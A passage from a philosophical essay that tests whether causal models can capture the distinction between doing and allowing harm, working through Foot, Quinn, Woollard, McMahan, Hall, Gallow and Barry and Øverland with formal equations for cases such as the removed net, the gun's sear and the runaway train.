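| Forbearing to prevent | Rolling freely | Puts no rock in its path | Destroyed | Allowing |

A bare causal graph doesn't contain the information in this table. Its arrows show which variables depend on which, but the modeller has to add the order of events. The modeller also has to identify the vehicle's rolling as one process, and specify whether it was under way before the agent acted and how it would have continued without the agent. These additions are reasonable, and in this example none of them requires a moral judgement.

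They still don't produce Foot's classification. Whether the vehicle would have gone over the cliff if left alone separates forbearing to prevent from the other three relations, and whether it was already rolling separates initiating from the other three. Neither separates sustaining from enabling, since in both cases the vehicle was rolling and would have stopped short of the cliff without the agent. Woollard raises this problem for Foot, saying it is unclear how a sequence that would have stopped without the agent's contribution differs from one that would have stopped because of an obstacle the agent removed. The only difference left in the equations is whether the agent affects H by acting on the vehicle, as with a push, or on something that would have stopped it, as with a kick.

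It can also be unclear whether a process was already under way. Quinn objected to Foot with the case of a man who always fires up his aged neighbour's furnace before the fuel runs out, though he has never promised to. One day he rushes off to save five friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. Quinn thought that the man obviously allows this death, but that nothing was threatening the neighbour before he left. Samuel Rickless replied that the cold weather was already a threat, which the man had been holding off. Woollard agrees, and adds that the man allows the death because his failure isn't part of the sequence, whenever the sequence began. Quinn had anticipated this kind of reply, and objected that if we simply stipulate that a death arising from a failure to help always continues some earlier sequence, we are relying on the idea of inaction, which Foot wanted to do without.

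The neighbour's case closely resembles the actor's. In both, nothing is wrong until someone fails to do what he normally does, and a model needs only one equation, in which the bad result occurs if he doesn't do it. Yet on Foot's view the actor spoils the performance, while the man with the furnace lets his neighbour freeze. One possible explanation is that cold kills the neighbour, whereas no separate process spoils the performance, because the actor's absence is part of what it is for the performance to be spoiled. Another is that the actor was supposed to turn up, while Quinn stipulates that the other man made no promise. If the second explanation is right, the classification depends on who had a duty to do what, and the account fails the independence test.

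The first explanation raises a different problem for causal models. Woollard points out, following Bennett, that people also do and allow things without causing them. A person who has promised not to sit down breaks the promise *in* sitting down, but his sitting doesn't cause the breach. Similarly, someone can put people in danger by reporting them to the Gestapo, or leave them in danger by not lying about where they are hiding. The danger begins or continues as soon as the agent has spoken or kept silent, before anyone comes for them. Foot's account can apply to such cases, but a graph whose arrows all stand for causation leaves them out.

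### Dependence and production

The difference between pushing the vehicle and kicking away the rock is an instance of a more general contrast. Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that there are two kinds of causation, dependence and production. One event *depends* on another if it would not have occurred without the other. One event *produces* another if it helps bring it about. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. When Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later, her throw produces the breaking, though the breaking doesn't depend on it.

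Hall's example of dependence without production is a bombing raid. Suzy is flying to her target, and an enemy pilot would shoot her down if Billy didn't shoot him down first. The bombing depends on Billy because he prevents something that would have prevented it, which philosophers call double prevention. But nothing passes from Billy to the bomb, and he may be nowhere near Suzy's route. Kicking away the rock has the same structure.

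Hall thinks that production obeys three principles that dependence violates. First, a continuous series of intermediate causes in space and time connects a producer to its effect. Second, if one event produces a second and the second produces a third, the first produces the third. Third, a process's own character and the laws of nature determine whether it is productive, regardless of what else is nearby. The third principle explains why Baxter, the second assassin, doesn't matter. The sequence from Sassan's trigger to Victor's death is the same whether or not Baxter is watching.

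Hall defines production using sets of events. A set of events at one time is sufficient for a later event if the laws of nature guarantee the later event given that everything in the set happens *and nothing else happens at that time*. The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. In simple cases, only one minimally sufficient set exists at each moment before the effect, and its members are the producers. Hall also requires that the sets at different moments fit together. For cases with backups, he looks for a matching process in simpler surroundings.

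When Ann pushes Carl, the set has to include her push, because without it Carl stays on the bank. Once he is in the river, his floundering in deep water is sufficient for his death if nothing else happens, so Ben's failure to throw the rope isn't in the set. Redescribing the failure as the event of keeping hold of the rope doesn't change this, because if we remove that event and put nothing in its place, no rope reaches Carl and he still drowns. Hall's test therefore separates Ann from Ben however the modeller names the variables, because it relies on the idea of nothing else happening, which is an inaction baseline extended from one agent to the whole world.

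The test also gives the right results in the cases that are problems for Bennett. If Henry keeps still and dust settles on the circuit, the dust would have settled even if nothing else had happened, so his stillness doesn't produce Bill's death. If he waves at the motion detector, the wave is in the set, so it does produce the death. The test also correctly counts the man who sits motionless on someone's chest as producing her suffocation, because his weight helps suffocate her. The actor is a harder case because Hall's definition implies that omissions never produce anything. An actor who stays at home therefore doesn't produce a spoiled performance, and Foot needs another explanation of why he spoils it.

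Even if production and doing harm coincided, someone would have to explain why production matters morally. Hall thinks that dependence is normally what counts when people decide what to do. If a poor player wants only for his team to win, and it is certain to win without him, he should stay on the sidelines, even though he might help to produce the victory by playing. Production matters to a decision only if the agent cares how the result comes about. Hall's example is someone who minds helping to produce something awful that would have happened anyway. Defenders of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing think that people should mind this, so Hall's distinction leaves room for their view without supporting it.

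### How guns work

Shooting someone is about as clear a case of doing harm as there is, and Foot uses it as one. But in many guns, as Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out, the trigger doesn't push anything towards the victim. It disconnects the sear, a catch that holds back a spring, and the spring then uncoils and propels the bullet. Let T = 1 if someone pulls the trigger, C = 1 if the sear is holding the spring, W = 1 if the spring is compressed, and G = 1 if the gun fires:

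C = 1 − T
G = W × (1 − C)

These equations have the same form as those for the rock. If the vehicle is rolling fast enough (F = 1) towards a rock, and nobody pushes the vehicle or adds another rock, then B = 1 − K and H = S × (1 − B). Pulling the trigger removes the sear, just as kicking removes the rock. If double prevention isn't production, the gunman doesn't produce his victim's death, and if removing an obstacle is only enabling, he merely allows it. Woollard uses the gun to argue against two other accounts of what belongs to a sequence. One requires a chain of purely positive facts, but a link between the gunman and the death is that the sear is no longer in place. The other requires a transfer of energy, and no energy passes from the gunman to the victim.

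Adding times and speeds to the model doesn't distinguish firing a gun from pulling a plug. The bullet was at rest until the gunman acted, whereas the vehicle was already moving. But water behind a plug is also at rest, and Foot uses pulling the plug as an example of enabling. Philosophers who want to treat the removal of a barrier differently in different cases look to whose barrier it was and what it was for.

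A modeller could also leave out the sear. Few people know how a trigger works, and an equation on which the gun fires if someone pulls the trigger is correct. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (Gallow 2018) shows that this choice changes whether the model contains production, which Gallow defines as a path on which every variable departs from its default value, and each does so because the one before it does. A variable's default is its normal or inert state, which the modeller has to specify. If the sear's default is to hold nothing, the path from the trigger through the sear to the shot isn't productive, because the sear takes its default value when someone pulls the trigger.

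The model can then be simplified in two steps. The spring is compressed throughout, so W can be replaced by 1, which leaves G = 1 − C. The sear now has one cause and one effect, so C can be replaced by 1 − T:

G = 1 − (1 − T) = T

Only the variables for the trigger and the shot remain. Both depart from their defaults, so pulling the trigger now counts as producing the shot, and the gunman counts as a producer, even though the gun is unchanged. Gallow argues that removing variables in this way turns one correct model into another, as long as each remaining equation can still yield every value of its variable and any intermediate variable removed has a single cause and at most one effect.

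Someone who thinks that production is a feature of the world could answer that the more detailed model is the right guide. But then most shootings of this kind are not production, and production no longer matches doing harm. If the simpler model is good enough, the modeller can simplify the vehicle case in the same way, to H = K, and kicking away the rock becomes production too. The modeller could also count the missing sear as a departure from the default, since sears normally hold. But rocks normally stay where they are, so the modeller would have to say why the missing rock is different.

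Gallow's own solution is a broader relation called productive causation. Roughly, only the cause and the final effect have to depart from their defaults, while the variables between them may have default values. Paths that branch and rejoin must meet a further condition. Adding or removing variables of the kind just described doesn't change whether one event is a productive cause of another. Gallow thinks this suits our practice of blaming people, which needn't be sensitive to discoveries about double prevention. That seems right about guns, since nobody would blame a murderer less after learning about the sear.

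Productive causation classifies the main cases correctly. If inactivity is the default, Ann's push and the gunman's shot are productive causes, and Ben's failure to throw the rope is not. But kicking away the rock is also a productive cause of the vehicle's destruction, so productive causation can't distinguish what Foot calls enabling from what she calls initiating or sustaining. A causal model can represent that difference only if it describes the mechanism in detail, but then it wrongly classifies the gunman as merely enabling harm.

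### The most direct contribution

Quinn, who criticised both Foot and Bennett, based his account on the difference between action and inaction. An agent may contribute to a harm in several ways, so Quinn considers only the contribution that explains it most directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one contribution explains a harm more directly than a second if the second helps to explain the harm only by explaining the first. The agent does harm if his most direct contribution is an action, and allows harm if it is an inaction.

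Suppose Ben walks home while Carl is drowning. Walking is an action, but it explains Carl's death only by explaining why Ben didn't throw the rope. Not throwing the rope is his most direct contribution, so he allows the death. The rescue worker who drives past the trapped man, Charlie, also allows a death. Driving to the hospital is an action, but Charlie dies because nobody frees him from the boulder's path.

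A causal model can represent this part of the account. Let J = 1 if Ben walks home, R = 1 if he throws the rope and D = 1 if Carl dies. With Carl already in the water, walking home affects his death only through the rope, so that

(M, u) ⊨ [R ← 0, J ← j] D = 1, whether j is 0 or 1.

If we hold fixed that Ben doesn't throw the rope, whether he walks home makes no difference to the outcome. To find an agent's most direct contribution, the modeller looks for the fact about him that, once held fixed, means the rest of his conduct makes no further difference. The only extra information the modeller needs is which variables describe the agent.

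The account gives sensible results in several hard cases. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* notes that Baxter does not change the result, because Sassan's most direct contribution is pulling the trigger, which is an action even though Victor would have died anyway. The sear does not change the result either. But kicking away a rock is also an action, so Quinn seems to count every active removal of a barrier as doing harm. He allowed that his account might need amending here.

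The model doesn't show whether the most direct contribution is an action. Quinn thought that this needed no further analysis. Bennett objected that we can't apply the account unless we can already tell which ways of behaving are actions. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* asks why pushing a boulder shouldn't count as failing to perform the action of leaving it where it is. Quinn's account can use Bennett's count of movements, or a test of what would be true if the agent didn't exist, to settle which description picks out an action, but it then faces the same difficulties as the test it uses.

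### The train

Quinn thought that a person could kill without acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a man on a train taking him towards drowning people he wants to save. The man sees someone tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train, but he lets it run on so that he can reach the others, and it crushes the person on the track. According to Quinn, he kills that person. The train acts as his agent by taking him where he wants to go, so its action counts as his contribution. This is why Quinn's full definition includes the actions of objects as well as a person's own actions.

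In another version, the man has some different reason for not stopping the train, and he wouldn't have minded if someone else had stopped it. In that case, Quinn thinks, he doesn't kill. Let M = 1 if the train is moving, B = 1 if the man stops it and H = 1 if it hits the person on the track. Then in both versions

H = M × (1 − B)

with M = 1, B = 0 and H = 1. The train follows the same course, the man leaves the same brake alone, and the person on the track dies in the same way. Any definition that uses only this equation and these values must treat the two versions alike, whatever default it uses and whichever variables it freezes.

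A modeller could add the man's reasons. Let G = 1 if he wants the train to carry on to the drowning people, and O = 1 if he has some other reason for leaving the brake alone:

B = (1 − G) × (1 − O)

In the first version G = 1 and O = 0, and in the second G = 0 and O = 1. The model now represents the difference, but G and O play identical roles in the equation, and each affects the person on the track only by affecting the brake. By the test of directness, the man's failure to brake is still his most direct contribution in both versions. To get Quinn's result, we must add a rule that the train's action counts as the man's own when he wants the train to continue for his purposes. The equations don't supply this rule, which depends on what G stands for.

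The rule passes the independence test, because one can find out why the man left the brake alone without deciding whether he was allowed to. His purpose also isn't the intention that matters in the doctrine of double effect. He only wants the train to keep going; he doesn't want the person on the track to die and would be glad if the ropes came loose. Not everyone will agree that this is enough to make him a killer, but the rule helps with a case that gave inaction baselines trouble. Someone who takes the wheel of a moving car didn't set it in motion, and it would still have hit the pedestrian ahead if he had done nothing. If he holds his course because he wants to get where he is going, Quinn's rule implies that he kills the pedestrian, while a passer-by with a remote control and no interest in the journey only lets the pedestrian die. To apply the rule to software that has taken over the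 car, one would first have to say whether the software has a purpose that the car's motion serves, and the equation for the brakes can't settle this because it is the same either way.

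## Woollard: substantial facts, belongings and the removal of barriers

Foot classified every removal of a barrier as allowing harm, while Quinn's account seems to count every removal as doing harm. Woollard thinks the classification depends on whose barrier it is. In one example, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who cannot move, and a parked car is in its path. Bob urgently needs to get to hospital, so he drives the car away, and the boulder kills Victor. If the car is Bob's, Woollard holds that he merely allows the death, because he only stops his own property from protecting Victor. If the car is Victor's, she holds that Bob does harm, even though he makes the same movements and the boulder takes the same path.

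### Substantial facts

Woollard starts by distinguishing a harmful sequence from its background conditions. When someone pushes a boulder down a slope and it crushes Victor, the boulder's rolling is part of the sequence that kills him. The fact that no wall stood in the way is only a background condition, although a wall would have saved him. Woollard calls a fact *substantial* if it is of a kind suited to be part of a sequence. An agent does harm if an unbroken series of substantial facts runs from her behaviour to the harm. She merely allows the harm if her behaviour is relevant to it but there is no such series.

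A fact can be substantial for any of three reasons.

- It may be positive. Woollard relies here on something like Bennett's idea that positive facts are informative, while negative facts rule out very little. Her book *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), as a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, adds facts that put something above a certain point on a natural scale, such as the fact that the temperature is over 28 degrees.
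- It may be negative but contrary to *normal presuppositions*, the background assumptions that people take for granted. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, gives the example of Smith, who puts on an oxygen mask and sucks all the oxygen out of Jones's house. The absence of oxygen is a negative fact, but people presuppose that houses contain air, so Smith does harm. The actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance for the same reason.
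- It may be *relatively substantial*, which means substantial in relation to one particular harm. This applies to the absence of a barrier that belonged to the victim, such as a parachute that someone takes out of his pack before he jumps. In the book's version, it also applies if a third party had legitimately authorised the barrier to protect the victim, or if the victim had a claim to it that didn't rest on need.

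To put the case of the car into a causal model, let C = 1 if Bob drives the car away, B = 1 if the car is in the boulder's path and H = 1 if the boulder hits Victor:

B = 1 − C
H = 1 − B

Bob's driving is a positive fact, but it is relevant to Victor's death solely through the absence of the car. If we hold that absence fixed, the driving makes no further difference:

(M, u) ⊨ [B ← 0, C ← c] H = 1, whether c is 0 or 1.

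The verdict therefore depends on whether B = 0 is a substantial fact. Woollard's definition has the same form as Gallow's definition of production, which requires a path on which every variable departs from its default. But Gallow assigns each variable a default, and for Woollard the same value, B = 0, is substantial if the car was Victor's and not if it was Bob's. B = 0 can also be substantial for one outcome and not for another. If plants grow where Victor's car used to block the sun, its absence is only a background condition of their growth.

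### Expectations, landslides and stabbings

Blair objects that expectations can change without changing who does harm. In an example from the book, a woman fed up with thieves removes the brake cable from her own car, and the next thief crashes and dies. She seems to do harm, supposedly because people presuppose that cars have brakes. Blair imagines a neighbourhood where thefts and missing brake cables are both routine, and the thieves know this. The missing cable then contradicts no presupposition, so on Woollard's account she merely allows the death. Likewise, a soldier who suffocates people with an oxygen-consuming bomb would merely allow their deaths in a war where such bombs have become common. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds a case on Mars, where Peter kills Paul by sucking the oxygen out of a cave. Everyone else presupposes that Mars has no oxygen, but Peter still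 seems to do harm.

Expectations can also turn allowing into doing. Suppose everyone on Ben's stretch of river assumes that a person holding a rope will throw it to someone drowning. Ben's failure to throw the rope to Carl then contradicts a normal presupposition, and so does the fact that no rope reached Carl. Both facts are substantial, which makes Ben's failure look like doing harm. To avoid this result, Woollard would have to say that presuppositions about ordinary decency don't count, though presuppositions about actors do. The reviewer makes a similar complaint about a man who doesn't go to church in a town where everyone goes. If his absence is part of a sequence leading to harm, a constraint against doing harm would require him to attend, which is the kind of demand Woollard wants the doctrine to protect people from.

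Another of Blair's objections concerns a negative fact in the middle of an obvious case of doing harm. X pushes Y's car down a slope towards a cliff. A rock at the bottom would stop the car, but the rolling car sets off a landslide that washes the rock away, and Y dies. The absence of the rock seems to break the series of substantial facts. Woollard replied to Blair that the push isn't relevant *solely* through this absence. Let P = 1 if X pushes the car and A = 1 if the rock is gone:

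A = P
H = P × A

If we hold A fixed at 1, H still depends on P, because the car has to be rolling to go over the cliff. By contrast, when we held the absence of Victor's car fixed, Bob's driving had no effect.

This reply works for the landslide, but Blair points out that it doesn't work for a stabbing. A knife through the heart kills by stopping the flow of blood to the brain. If we hold fixed that no blood is flowing, the stabbing makes no further difference, so the killer seems to be relevant only through a negative fact. Blair doubts that an appeal to normal presuppositions would help, since stabbing someone is still doing harm even where stabbings are common.

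Woollard could appeal to belongings instead. The victim's blood is his own, so its failure to reach his brain is relatively substantial, however common stabbings are. She also counts unclaimed natural resources that the victim is obviously using as his, which would cover the air in the war zone and probably the air in the cave on Mars. The brake cable belongs to the agent, but a rule Woollard introduced for guns may cover it. The sear that holds back a gun's spring belongs to the gunman, so its absence would ordinarily be a mere background condition. Woollard argues that the sear is more than a barrier, because without it the spring would never have been under pressure and there would have been no threat. She therefore counts a negative fact about the agent's property as substantial if that property is part of the harmful sequence. The crashing car is part of the sequence that kills the thief,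 so the missing cable could count as well.

These answers make normal presuppositions less important and belongings much more important. Ownership now matters beyond unusual cases about parked cars, since even a stabbing counts as doing harm partly because the blood belonged to the victim.

Blair's last objection is about backup causes. Woollard expects at least one fact in the sequence to depend counterfactually on what the agent did. But suppose Jones has rigged a gunman's weapon to fire by remote control if the gunman doesn't pull the trigger, so that the bullet would leave the barrel at exactly the same moment either way. Woollard suggested to Blair that if we describe the sequence more closely, we will always find some fact that depends on the agent, such as pressure on the trigger. Blair answered that a more elaborate backup could match any description. With causal models, we don't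 need to settle this dispute. We can hold fixed that Jones's device did not operate, as with the second assassin, and whether the gun fires then depends on the gunman. Woollard could accept this solution, since she already denies that relevance is simple counterfactual dependence.

### One model for two nets

The standard examples of barrier removal come from McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). In one, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man jumps from the top of a burning building. A firefighter quickly sets up a self-standing net beneath him and runs off to help elsewhere. The man's enemy takes the net away, and the man hits the ground and dies. In another version, the firefighter moves the net because five other people need it. McMahan classifies the enemy's act as killing and the firefighter's as letting die.

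Let J = 1 if the man jumps, N = 1 if someone sets up the net, R = 1 if someone takes it away, B = 1 if it is beneath him when he lands and H = 1 if he dies:

B = N × (1 − R)
H = J × (1 − B)

In both versions J, N and R are all 1, so B = 0 and H = 1. If we set R to 0, the net stays in place and the man lives. Removing the net is therefore a but-for cause of his death in both versions, and if the default is to leave the net alone, the harm is 1 in both. Adding an equation for the five other people, who die if R = 0, would represent the firefighter's reason for moving the net, but it wouldn't change the equations for the man who jumped.

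The equations also stay the same whoever set up or owns the net. To record who set it up, the modeller has to specify which agent controls which variable. The firefighter controls both N and R, while the enemy controls only R. If the default is that the agent does nothing from the beginning, the man would have died without the firefighter but lived without the enemy, so the harm is 0 for the firefighter and 1 for the enemy. The same method distinguished a driver who hits a pedestrian from a passer-by with a remote control.

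This matches McMahan's verdicts, but it depends on who set up the net, not on who owns it. Suppose the man kept his own net for emergencies and the firefighter only unfolded it. The firefighter still controls both N and R, so the harm is still 0. But on Woollard's account, the firefighter now does harm by moving the net, just as Bob does harm by driving away Victor's car.

### Is ownership a causal variable?

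A modeller who wants to include ownership can add a variable O that records whether the net belongs to the man who jumps, to the firefighter or to someone else. For O to affect his death, some change in O would have to change H. Once the net is gone, no change in O does this:

(M, u) ⊨ [R ← 1, O ← o] H = 1, for every value o.

A net also catches people equally well whoever owns it, so O has no effect when the net is in place. Ownership could affect whether someone takes the net, since many people hesitate to take what isn't theirs, and the modeller could represent this by making R depend on O. But on Woollard's account, the removal's classification changes with O even when we hold the removal itself fixed. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, argue similarly against McMahan that in one clear sense a person who removes aid does the same thing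 whatever his rights over it.

Adding a variable K, with K = 1 if the removal is a case of doing harm, and making K depend on O would give O an effect, but it would also put a rule of classification among the causal equations. Transferring the net to the man who jumped changes what kind of act the removal is, but it doesn't cause the removal to be a case of doing harm in the way that removing the net causes him to hit the ground.

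An intervention on O is also hard to define. A sale or a gift is an ordinary event, but by belonging Woollard means a moral relation, not legal title. In her sense, something belongs to a person if he stands in a relationship to it, not based on need, that gives him a privileged say over its present use. A car Bob has rented or borrowed therefore belongs to him for the time being. A causal model can represent the payment and the handing over of the keys, but the claim that these events give Bob a privileged say over the car is a moral one.

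Woollard accepts that her analysis has this moral input and thinks it should. In her view, the distinction between doing and allowing harm is fundamentally about whether one person intrudes on another, which depends on what belongs to whom. McMahan (2005), in *On Harming and Killing*, also admits that his account uses ownership, but denies that he classifies acts by whether they are permissible. He imagines a poor man who would become rich by stealing a wallet containing a million dollars. On McMahan's account, you let the man remain poor if you stop him from taking your wallet, but you make him poor if you stop him from taking someone else's, even though you are equally entitled to do either.

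The example shows that we can decide who owns the net without deciding whether the firefighter may, overall, move it to save five people. But ownership is partly a moral matter. In the article to which McMahan was replying, Persson and Savulescu pointed out that resources properly belonging to someone are surely resources that he may rightfully use, and Woollard would agree that ownership brings duties. Saying that the net belongs to the man who jumps partly means that other people must leave it alone unless they have a good enough reason not to. Woollard's analysis therefore fails the independence test in these cases, because we must decide who had duties concerning the barrier before we can decide who did the harm, though it fails less badly than a definition that assumes from the start that the removal was wrong.

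A person's own body is the clearest example of something that belongs to her. Kingma and Woollard (2024), in *Can You Do Harm to Your Fetus?*, apply the analysis to pregnancy. They treat the pregnant woman's body as a barrier that protects the fetus, and drinking or smoking as contaminating that barrier. They argue that this differs morally from standard cases of doing harm, since her behaviour affects the fetus only because the fetus is using the barrier. Reed and Hershenov (2026), in *Non-Standard Doing of Harm Without a Justificatory Bypass*, reply that the harm can still be wrongful, though less so than the same harm to someone who doesn't depend on her. In the discussion of their commentary, one participant raises the case of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that can cause severe birth defects after a single dose. It would be strange to classify taking it as merely allowing harm.

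The victim's use of the barrier can't be enough to determine whether the agent does or allows harm. In a causal model, if U = 1 when the victim uses something, C = 1 when the agent has contaminated it, and H = 1 when the victim is harmed, then H = U × C. The same equation applies to a poisoned teapot, which harms only those who drink from it, and the poisoner clearly does harm. If contamination during pregnancy is different, the reason must be that the pregnant woman contaminates her own body.

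### McMahan's three factors

On McMahan's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an agent who removes a barrier merely allows harm if he provided the barrier and it was either not self-sustaining or not yet operative. The firefighter's net is self-sustaining, but it is not yet operative because nobody has landed in it. The firefighter therefore lets the man die by moving it, while the enemy, who did not provide the net, kills him by moving it.

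A causal model can represent a version of each factor.

| Factor | What a causal model can represent | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent provided the barrier | Which agent's act put it in place | Providing something merely by owning it |
| The barrier is self-sustaining | Whether it would stay in place without further effort | Whether it continues to use the provider's property |
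| The barrier is operative | Whether it had begun to protect the victim before the removal | Nothing, if the variables have times |

For example, let Bₜ = 1 if the net is in place at time t, and Rₜ = 1 if someone removes it then. A self-standing net follows the equation

Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ × (1 − Rₜ).

If the firefighter has to hold the net up, let Aₜ = 1 while he does so. The equation becomes

Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ × Aₜ × (1 − Rₜ).

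We can choose between these equations without making a moral judgment. However, McMahan's account requires more than they contain, as Bennett's case of the donation cancelled by phone shows. In McMahan's version, the money would have saved the villagers' lives. Intuitively, the client merely allows their deaths. McMahan's account gives this result only if the client counts as the provider of the aid, even though the accountant was putting it in place. Woollard points out that the client can count as the provider only because the money is his.

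Woollard also gives a version in which the aid is self-sustaining and operative. Interest from the client's bank account has gone to the village automatically every month, and the villagers have fed themselves with it for over a year. She thinks the client still merely allows harm if he withdraws the money, though he may have a responsibility to give them notice. If the money were the villagers' own, he would be doing harm by taking it. McMahan himself, in a passage that Persson and Savulescu quote, denies that aid is self-sustaining if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, even when nobody has to do anything to keep it going.

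His later reply to them points towards a test without this moral element. Suppose a thief has your kidney transplanted into himself and lives with it for a long time. McMahan had thought that taking it back would merely be letting the thief die, but he now accepts that it would be killing him, because the thief has gained stable possession of the kidney, even though it is still yours by right. Similarly, a man who stole your money years ago and lives on it would still be rich if you died, whereas a guest who lives in your mansion and wears your clothes is not rich independently of you.

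This comparison is one that a causal model can make. Let E = 1 if the provider is still there to provide, and S = 1 if the victim still has the support he needs. The support is independent of the provider if

(M, u) ⊨ [E ← 0] S = 1.

The test replaces a question about rights with a question about what would happen, but it changes some verdicts. If the villagers would go on receiving interest after the client's death, they seem to have the money independently of him, so his withdrawing it would count as doing harm, whereas Woollard's account implies that he would be allowing harm. The original net is also a problem for the test, because it would stay up if the firefighter died. McMahan therefore still needs the rule about aid that is not yet operative to conclude that the firefighter lets the man die.

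Persson and Savulescu think any such account will give peculiar results. McMahan accepts that a man who takes the fish he has bred out of his aquarium lets them die, since he provided the water. If one fish from the sea has slipped in among them, McMahan has to say, according to Persson and Savulescu, that the man kills that fish but lets the others die.

### Four positions on removing barriers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four positions on removing barriers. Quinn and Bennett treat every removal as doing harm, while Samuel Rickless treats every removal as allowing it. McMahan and Woollard count some removals as doing and some as allowing, and other philosophers put removals in a separate category. Two other cases help to compare these positions. In one, a doctor who has just connected a patient to a respirator unplugs it to save five others. In the other, an executioner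 pulls a lever that opens the trap door beneath an innocent man with a noose around his neck.

| | Quinn and Bennett | Rickless | McMahan | Woollard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enemy takes the net | Does harm | Allows harm | Does harm | Does harm |
| Firefighter moves his own net to save five | Does harm | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| Doctor unplugs the respirator to save five | Does harm | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm |
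| Client cancels the donation | Does harm | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| Executioner opens his own trap door | Does harm | Does harm | May only allow harm | Does harm |

Harm formulas whose default is to leave the barrier alone agree with Quinn and Bennett in every row. Their view is simple and doesn't rely on ownership, but it conflicts with what many people think about the respirator and the donation. In *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, Bronner (2018) uses the name "Standard View" for the claim that a doctor who withdraws life-sustaining treatment allows the patient to die and doesn't kill him. British judges took this view in 1993, when they authorised the removal of a feeding tube from Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state. Persson and Savulescu argue that the doctors caused Bland's death, since removing the tube changed his situation in a way that led to it.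 They add that causing a death isn't always killing. On their view, a doctor who withdraws treatment causes the patient's death, but the disease kills him.

For Woollard, whether a doctor who unplugs a patient's respirator does harm or allows it depends on the patient's claim to the machine. If he has no claim apart from his need, and the hospital can reassign its machines, the doctor only withdraws the hospital's own aid. An enemy who sneaked in and unplugged the same machine would do harm, because the hospital meant the patient to use it. If the hospital had promised patients that they could keep their machines for as long as they needed them, the doctor too might count as doing harm, even though the machine would work in the same way.

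Rickless suggests that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment and makes him seem to kill the man who jumped. In Rickless's view, the firefighter merely allows the man to die by moving the net to save five others, and so would a passer-by who moved it for the same reason. The passer-by is a useful test because he neither acts from malice nor provided the net. But his case also adds five people to save, which may lead people to excuse him even if they don't think he merely allowed the death. Malice also can't be the whole explanation, because Bob has none when he drives away in Victor's car. In *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, Woollard (2019) imagines that a snake has bitten Bob and that he needs a car to reach hospital in time. She thinks that he may take his own car but not Victor's, although his motive is the same.

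The gallows case is difficult for everyone who classifies some removals of barriers as allowing harm, since the trap door is a barrier that keeps the man from falling. Rickless replies that nothing was threatening the man before the executioner pulled the lever, so the executioner started a new harmful sequence. McMahan's account may imply that the executioner merely allows the death if he owns the trap door, because keeping it closed continues to use his property. Woollard can apply her rule for guns because the trap door is part of the apparatus that kills the man, but this requires treating the trap door and the noose as a single thing. It is unclear whether the rule would still apply if the two had different owners.

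Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, who defend enabling harm as a third category, can deal with the gallows without asking who owns it. They say that an agent clearly does harm if her action is relevant to the harm and a complete causal process links the two. She *enables* harm if her action is relevant but no complete process links it to the harm. In simple cases, the process transfers energy from the agent to the victim, but it can also release stored energy. If Sue removes a rock that is holding a cart still at the top of a hill, and the cart rolls down and injures Bill, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she removes a rock that would have stopped it, she enables harm. On this view, opening a trap door and pulling a trigger seem to be ways of doing harm, because each releases something that was at rest. Pulling a plug that holds back water would also be doing harm, although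 Foot used it as an example of enabling.

A causal model can represent this difference by including the cart's motion. Let B = 1 if the rock is in place, M = 1 if the cart is moving and H = 1 if the cart injures Bill.

- If the rock holds the cart still, M = 1 − B and H = M.
- If the cart is already rolling, M = 1 whatever happens to the rock, and H = 1 − B.

These inputs are physical, so the distinction passes the independence test, at least for rocks and carts. Barry and Øverland think it also matters morally, because people can be required to sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it. They say that people disagree about how to classify enabling and change their minds when they learn what the agent knew or intended. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, by Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, offers experimental evidence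 for enabling as a third category.

Woollard objects that the steps of a harmful sequence aren't connected by energy. A registrar can marry a couple by pronouncing them married, and a legislature can change people's lives by enacting a law, but we don't trace the flow of energy in either case. She also objects that the third category, enabling, combines cases that differ morally. Driving away Bob's car and driving away Victor's both count as enabling, as do moving the firefighter's net and stealing it. Barry and Øverland mainly want to know whether rich countries contribute to global poverty, for example by negotiating unfavourable trade agreements. Woollard argues that even if such agreements only remove a barrier to harm, we still need to know what claim the poor had to that barrier.

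Matthew Hanser and Timothy Hall, two other defenders of a third category, do take ownership into account. Hanser calls the category "preventing people from being saved" and regards it as morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but as worse when the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent. Timothy Hall (not Ned Hall, who distinguished production from dependence) speaks of denials of resources and says that their moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource. Both therefore treat the enemy and the firefighter differently, as McMahan and Woollard do, but they use ownership to judge the removal rather than to classify it. A modeller who followed them could keep ownership out of the definition of doing harm, but would still need it to decide how much justification removing a net requires.

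## Cases with the same equations and a different moral status

The equations for the man who jumped are the same whether a firefighter moves the net or an enemy steals it, but many people think that the firefighter lets him die and the enemy kills him. This suggests a general argument, with two premises, against looking for the distinction between doing and allowing harm in a *bare* causal model, which contains only variables, their possible values, equations and a context.

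1. A verdict computed from a bare causal model depends only on its equations and values.
2. Some case of doing harm and some case of allowing harm have isomorphic models, with the agent's conduct in the same position in both.

If both premises are true, any calculation on bare models gives those two cases the same verdict, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

Isomorphic models have the same equations and values and differ only in what their variables stand for. Two models are isomorphic if their variables, and the possible values of those variables, can be paired so that every equation and actual value in one model turns into the corresponding equation and actual value in the other.

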